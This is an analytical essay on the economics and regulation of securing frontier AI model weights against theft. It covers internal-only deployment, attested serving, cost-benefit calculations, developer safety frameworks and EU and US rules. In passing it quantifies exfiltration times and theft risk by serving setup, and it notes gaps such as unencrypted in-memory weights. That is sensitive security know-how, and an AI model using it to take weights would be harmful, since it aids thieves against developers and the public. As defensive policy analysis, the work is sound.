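Anthropic reportedly earns more than 80% of its revenue from models under six months old, and holding back new models would put that revenue at risk. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which describes the S-1 filed on 26 October, dates the figure only to "last quarter". The last quarter before the filing was July to September, but the full accounts in that version of the S-1 ended in June. The article doesn't quote the passage containing the figure, so both the figure and the quarter are secondhand.

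If the figure does apply to the third quarter, recent models brought in about $13.6 billion. Some customers would buy an older Claude model if Anthropic held back the new ones. If customers responsible for half of that revenue left instead, Anthropic would lose $6.8 billion in a quarter. By comparison, encryption with badly tuned software that cut throughput by 35% would have added about $0.64 billion a quarter to Anthropic's serving costs in the first half of 2026.

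But the 80% includes new models of every size, even freshly distilled students, so it doesn't show that customers want the largest models. Data on what they buy is mixed. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reproduces July figures from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses. Opus 4.8 had 28.0% of spending and the more expensive Fable 5 had 8.0%. Willison thinks the price made Fable less popular, though thezvi also mentions a problem with how long Anthropic retains Fable customers' data.

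Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many companies' models, found a similar preference for cheaper models, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. Among Anthropic's models, 26% of teams used Sonnet 5.5, 22% used Haiku 5.5 and 18% used the more expensive Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 accounted for just over 14% of spending in October, more than any other model. A developer that sold only small models would keep most of its users but might lose its best-paying work.

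Companies are also watching their AI bills more closely and limiting how much engineers may spend, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. This should increase demand for small models. The same article reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, rose tenfold in under three months, so a developer whose models fall behind can lose customers quickly.

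Delaying a model's release is expensive because a lead doesn't last. In Vercel's figures, a typical model's use peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. If use keeps halving at that rate, it falls to a quarter of its peak in twelve weeks. Vercel's customers can switch models by changing a setting, but a bank that has spent months approving one model will move more slowly. Yeni Şafak reports that no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long, and that Epoch AI puts freely downloadable models only about four months behind. A developer that kept a model inside for three months might have about one month left before anyone could download something comparable.

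The same four months limit the value of secrecy, because a thief who steals an ordinary model gains only a few months over someone who waits and downloads a comparable one. Those months matter much more to the developer's rivals than to a criminal in no hurry. But four months is an average, and there may be dangerous exceptions, such as a model far ahead of the downloadable ones in finding software flaws.

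Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. thezvi attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models being weaker relative to the competition. Anthropic was using Model 2 internally for at least part of the third quarter, and releasing it might have helped. But Model 2 was only slightly better than Mythos 5, Anthropic was short of machines, and some large customers were moving staff to their own tools. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic would have earned by releasing Model 2.

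A model kept inside the company also earns nothing through the cloud companies, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic can still make money from such a model indirectly, by using it to help build the next model and to train the smaller models it sells.

### When the company itself is a large customer

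A model kept inside the company still needs a large fleet of servers if staff run thousands of agents on it. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, its value passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

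Estimates based on list prices overstate the number of machines, because serving cost Anthropic only about 15% of revenue in the first half of the year. Still, growth is so fast that a fleet that is small today may not be next year. Rijo quotes a new warning in the amended S-1 that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. A company that believes this has good reason to give its agents more machines.

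By a rough estimate, even heavy internal use might fit at one site. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September. If 5,000 people each keep ten agents running, and each replica of a large model fills four servers and handles 250 agents at once, the company needs 200 replicas, or 800 servers. Under the earlier risk assumptions, 800 servers at one site have a 1.08% annual risk of theft. Ten times as many servers would raise the risk to about 1.8%, still far below the 5.9% for six operators.

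Internal use is also easier to control. The developer knows every user, can let jobs wait when the machines are full, and can run the agents' code on separate machines that hold no weights. The 50,000 agents would together write 2 million tokens a second, which is 4.5 megabytes a second when the tokens are sent as numbers. A thief limited to that rate would need 2.6 days to take a terabyte, compared with 74 minutes for the public fleet of 10,000 servers.

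These advantages disappear if the developer treats all its machines as one pool. Anthropic manages its computing that way and rents most of it from other companies. A model that no customer can use may still be stored in several operators' buildings, wherever researchers found free machines. To get the benefit, the developer has to fix the permitted sites in advance and make researchers wait when those sites are full. The isolated fleets in the SL5 draft are meant for such internal use, but they take years to prepare.

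### Models that outsiders can't test

Holding back the strongest models also hides them from independent researchers, customers and the public. Users noticed the faults in Claude's servers in 2025 because they saw bad answers. A model used only internally gets fewer complaints about bad answers, all from people who work for the developer. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic admits that it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2's abilities than in its assessments of its public models. If agents running on such a model do much of a laboratory's research, outsiders may be unable to examine the laboratory's most important model.

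Outsiders don't need the weights to test a model. A developer can let them send requests from a supervised office, with the same limits on outgoing data that apply to its own staff. Anthropic has agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company, according to thezvi's reading of the S-1. A developer can also publish what it knows about a model without releasing the model, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

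These arrangements give outsiders less than a public release does. The developer chooses the evaluators and decides how long they may test, and a few dozen specialists won't try as many things as millions of users. But a public release requires putting the model's weights on the serving fleet, and stolen weights can't be taken back. A developer could let evaluators test the model for longer and publish their findings unedited, with little added risk that the weights will be stolen.

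## Who pays for protection and what makes them buy it

A developer that can afford a security measure may still have no financial reason to buy it. Suppose C is the measure's yearly cost, Δp is the fall in the annual chance of theft, and L is the developer's own loss if a theft happens. For a developer that looks only at its own accounts, the measure is worth buying if:

C < Δp × L

A theft can also harm people who have no say in the decision. If H is the harm to them, the measure is worth buying for society as a whole if:

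C < Δp × (L + H)

### One measure, two answers

In the earlier example of a developer with six operators, attested serving lowered the annual chance of theft from 5.9% to 1.7%. With well-tuned software, it reduces throughput by about 3%, which would cost about $150 million a year at Anthropic's serving costs in the first half of 2026.

Suppose a theft costs the developer 10% of its sales for four months. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, it would lose about $2.3 billion in revenue, or roughly $2 billion after subtracting the cost of serving those customers. The measure saves an expected 0.042 × $2 billion, or $84 million a year. That is less than its $150 million cost, so the developer doesn't buy it.

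Suppose the thief also does $10 billion of harm to others, for instance by using the model to break into companies' networks. The expected saving rises to 0.042 × $12 billion, or $504 million, more than three times the cost. The measure is now worth buying for society as a whole, but the developer would still lose $66 million a year if it bought it.

The size of the loss that justifies a measure depends heavily on the developer's situation:

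| Measure | Yearly cost | Fall in annual risk | Loss per theft at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested serving, six operators | $150 million | 4.2 points | $3.6 billion |
| The same with untuned software, 35% less throughput | $2.6 billion | 4.2 points | $62 billion |
| Attested serving, one operator | $150 million | 0.3 points | $50 billion |

These are illustrations, and nobody has a reliable figure for H, but the error is clearly toward spending too little on security. IAPS expects private firms to underspend because they don't bear the full cost of a breach. It counts harm to national security and to competitors among the costs that fall on others.

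### How much a theft costs the developer

The developer's own loss from a theft may be modest because models lose their commercial value quickly. Anthropic reportedly earns most of its revenue from models under six months old, and Epoch AI put freely downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. After that, customers who want a cheap substitute can use a downloadable model instead of a stolen one. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model may also keep it for its own use, in which case the developer might lose no customers.

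Shareholders could still lose a lot. Investors valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026, so a 0.2% fall in its share price would cost them more than the $3.6 billion in the table. Thieves would also learn something about the design of later models. A developer that takes these losses seriously might buy attested serving without outside pressure.

But the share price falls only if investors hear about the theft. IAPS notes that most AI companies don't have to report security incidents, and that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. An undiscovered theft doesn't damage the developer's reputation, but it may do more harm to others because nobody is prepared for it.

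The four-month lag also limits the harm to others, unless the stolen model has a dangerous ability that downloadable models still lack. But once the developer has replaced a model, it has little commercial reason to look for old copies on the disks of machines it no longer rents, even if those copies could still do damage.

### What developers promise

A developer can commit in advance to protections it might otherwise skip. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

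For weights, Anthropic's recommendations to the industry go well beyond its own commitments. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research, but its own plans don't include a commitment to serve Claude at SL4. For the weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing package, called ASL-3. For automated research, it plans to pursue ambitious research projects on security, keep detailed logs of AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats.

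Since May 2025, ASL-3 has excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's control from the attackers it is meant to stop. Anthropic argued that, for the weapons risk ASL-3 addresses, people were more likely to misuse the model by bypassing its safeguards than by stealing its weights, and that few employees would be able to steal them. That argument is weaker when the model runs on rented machines in several companies' data centers, where many more people work near the machines.

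Anthropic's (2026) page on the policy's history describes controls it planned for ASL-3 in 2024. Engineers would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval for access to weights, and that access would be temporary. The security team would review infrastructure changes, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding. If applied to serving, these controls would slow down setting up a new site, but an automatic system could still start replicas within a configuration that the security team had approved.

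The policy's more specific security goals are in a separate roadmap. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. About once a year, it hires an outside firm to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether the protections work.

GovAI, a research organisation, judges in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that others will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

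OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is worded more firmly. Version 2, from 2025, defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability and requires security practices for models that reach High. These include encryption, isolated workloads, physical security at data centers, strict limits on access, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. At Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, before it sells access to the model.

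The list doesn't specify which attackers the defences must stop, so OpenAI could meet it with quite different levels of security. OpenAI aligns its practices with general standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53. The Foundation for American Innovation found that such standards don't adequately define model weights as critical data or provide common terms for their theft. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which its internal safety group can't block but the board can reverse.

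Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 after finding that its Astra model may have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

### What the law requires

The European Union gives more detail on storing weights. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and notes that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. The code is optional, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026.

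ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists what the code asks of developers that sign it. They must:

- keep a secure internal register of every device and location where weights are stored
- prevent unauthorised copying to devices they don't manage
- protect weights in transport, at rest and in temporary storage
- restrict physical access to data centers to people who need it, and inspect the sites for intruders and unauthorised devices

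The register would change how a developer adds machines. In the earlier autoscaling example, a fleet that never exceeded 1,000 machines could go through 18,400 in a month. The code still allows this, but the program that starts each replica has to record where the weights went. Spot machines are harder to use under the code, because the developer would need assurance about physical access to any building where the cloud might place them.

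The code's security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers forgotten copies of old models. But it exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download for free. With downloadable models lagging by four months, a typical model might be exempt within half a year of its release.

Fines can give the developer more reason to pay for protection. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion. If every theft led to a fine that large, the private loss in the example would double to $4 billion, and attested serving would save an expected $168 million a year, just above its cost. But a theft alone doesn't prove that the developer broke the rules, so the expected fine is smaller.

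California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and sets no minimum level of protection. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The weights of a model that customers can only reach over the internet presumably count as unreleased, since nobody outside can download them. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature says it intends to create more transparency.

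The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Adding $1 million to the cost of a theft would raise the expected saving from attested serving by only $42,000 a year. Disclosure may have more effect, because customers and investors can hold a developer to what it has published.

Disclosures written to comply with the Californian and European rules can leave out important details of how weights are protected. In one such disclosure, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights at rest and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and has the buildings that host the weights inspected. It doesn't mention encrypting weights in memory while a model runs, which is when an operator could most easily read them. The list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI may do this anyway.

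New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it, went beyond disclosure and required reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group campaigns for stricter federal rules. New York has since amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027. A duty to be "reasonable" leaves courts or regulators to decide whether a developer should have used attested machines, and they could become stricter as such machines become common.

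### Whether the rules reach the companies that host the weights

Most of these rules apply to the developer, although another company may control the building and the host software.

| Instrument | Who enforces it | How it reaches operators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's own officers and board | An officer reviews major contracts |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's leadership and board | OpenAI vets and monitors suppliers |
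| EU code | European Commission | The developer must control devices and sites |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Through whatever practices the developer publishes |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state, from January 2027 | Through the developer's duties |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | It addresses operators directly |

A developer can pass its duties on to the operator by contract, but if it is short of machines, it may have to accept the operator's usual terms, or sign first and negotiate inspections later. It would not face this choice if a rule applied to every operator.

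NIST's draft comes closest to such a rule. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but emphasizes operators most. The draft is voluntary for private companies. Wiley Rein thinks the final version may become part of federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications did. An operator that wanted government business would then have to comply at least where it served the government, and might find it simpler to use the same protections for all its customers.

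### Customers who pay for their own secrets

Some customers want to send an AI model medical records or bank data without letting the cloud company see them. The machines that protect this data can also protect the model's weights, so these customers might pay for protection that the developer wouldn't buy on its own.

Bajarin (2026), in *Confidential AI*, estimates that cloud companies charge 20 to 30% more for confidential machines in regulated industries. He calls this a working estimate that he has yet to trace to price lists. He expects customers who currently aren't allowed to send their data to an AI service to bring in more revenue than the higher prices do, about twice as much in his illustrative base case. Bajarin sells research to investors looking for companies that will benefit, so his figures need independent confirmation.

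The premium also goes to whoever rents out the machines. If a developer has to pay it, protection costs far more than the 3% slowdown alone. On the hypothetical $24 server, a 20% higher rent and the slowdown together raise the cost of a million tokens from $1.11 to $1.37. At a price of $2, the gross margin falls from 44% to 31%. Raising the price 20% as well, to $2.40, would bring the margin back to about 43%.

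A developer that pays no such premium to the cloud bears only the cost of the slowdown, about 3.4 cents per million tokens, so it needs fewer customers willing to pay extra for protection. If those customers pay an extra 40 cents per million tokens, they need to buy only about 9% of all tokens to cover the cost of protecting the whole fleet.

However, the developer can put those customers on attested machines at one operator and leave the other five operators as they are. Under the earlier assumptions, this reduces the annual chance of theft only from 5.9% to 5.6%, compared with 1.7% if the developer protects all six. The customers still get the protection they paid for, because their data passes only through the attested machines, but the weights remain exposed on all the others.

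### When hiding prompts also hides weights

Customers and developers want the same protection when both distrust the operator. A customer's text and the model's weights pass through the same processor and accelerator, so hardware that keeps the operator out of their memory protects both. The customer can check the attestation report before sending any data, just as the developer does before releasing its key.

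The customer's and developer's interests diverge when the customer distrusts the developer. A bank might ask for a model that runs entirely inside its usual cloud, so that the developer never sees its prompts. The cloud company can offer this on ordinary machines by running the model itself and keeping the developer's staff out, but its administrators can then read the weights. If the cloud company didn't already hold the weights, this arrangement gives one more company access to them.

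Conversely, a developer can protect its weights without giving customers any privacy from the developer. It might serve its model on attested machines that the operator can't read, but have those machines send a record of every conversation to its own staff.

Customers and the developer may disagree about which software to approve, even on the same attested machine. Customers would prefer a program that can't store or forward what they write. The developer may want records to catch people who misuse the model or train imitations on its answers. OpenAI's framework lists monitoring users' requests as one safeguard it could rely on for models rated High. Automatic filters could run inside the protected machine and report only suspicious requests, but customers would have to trust the filters.

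Customers may also accept less protection than the weights need. A hospital mostly needs to protect its data from curious administrators and criminals who would sell it, whereas the most capable states may want the weights. The hospital may well pay for encrypted memory, but it has little reason to pay for shielded walls or tamper-resistant chips.

### The fear of losing to a careless rival

One objection to heavy protection is that it can make the world less safe. If a careful developer spends months securing its machines while a careless one keeps releasing models, customers move to the careless one, which gains the revenue and influence that support future models. Anthropic gives this as its reason for rewriting its policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

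There is some evidence that caution slows AI developers and weakens their competitive position. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said pausing the training of its strongest models hurt its competitive position. But both statements are OpenAI's own account of how it was affected, and they concern safety measures in general, most of which are unrelated to protecting weights on serving machines.

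The objection also applies much more to some protections than to others. A 3% slowdown hardly delays a release, but a rule that kept new models off a cheap site until the site had passed a long inspection could delay one. The isolated fleets in the SL5 draft might keep a model off the market altogether.

Both companies' policies make their protections depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic commits to matching its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case that those models are safe.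 If just one competitor finds a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

A developer can rarely see how well a competitor guards its weights, so these conditions are hard to check. Published attestation results or outside audits would make them easier to apply.

### Spreading the cost

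A common standard removes the part of the cost that comes from acting alone. Suppose the $150 million measure also delays new models slightly, and a developer that adopts it alone loses 1% of its sales to rivals. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, it would lose about $580 million a year in gross profit:

| | Developer acts alone | All developers must act |
|---|---|---|
| Slower serving | $150 million | $150 million |
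| Profit lost to rivals | $580 million | None |
| Total cost to the developer | $730 million | $150 million |
| Expected harm avoided, to the developer and others | $504 million | $504 million |

Adopting the measure alone costs a developer more than the total harm the measure prevents. Rivals gain most of the profit the developer loses, so the cost to society is smaller. Under a common rule, each developer pays only for the slowdown, and the measure is worth its cost. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, make a similar argument for common safety standards. Their proposal mainly concerns limits on how capable models may become, and it doesn't specify who would enforce them.

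This works only if the rule covers all serious competitors. An American standard wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory, which is why Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules. Anthropic also suggests that developers under a credible common regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. That would matter a great deal to a company that rents machines from Google and SpaceX, but the regime would have to cover those two companies' data centers as well as their models.

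A standard can also be too rigid or too weak. If it prescribed one kind of chip, it could shut out cheaper ones that were just as secure. If it codified what most companies already do, it would add paperwork without stopping a capable attacker. IAPS proposes starting with current best practice and raising the level in phases. It argues that a recognised standard would also let careful companies prove their security to customers, investors and insurers, so a company paying for security would earn revenue from some of the benefit it creates for others.

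Public funding makes sense for protections that no single developer has enough reason to develop. Suppose it costs $1 billion to design an accelerator that resists physical attacks, and each of eight developers would gain $200 million from it. No developer would pay the full $1 billion, even though the eight together would gain $1.6 billion. A chip maker could recover the cost by selling to all eight, but it would fund the design only if it expected them to buy. IAPS recommends government funding for research on such chips, on secure supply chains and on preventing weights from leaving a data center.

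Taxpayers would then help pay to protect very profitable companies. That is easier to justify for research that every developer can use than for guards at one company's building. A government could also pay indirectly, by buying AI services only from well-protected sites at a price that covers the extra cost. Neither approach guarantees secrecy. IAPS acknowledges that foreign attackers frequently break into high-security government systems too.
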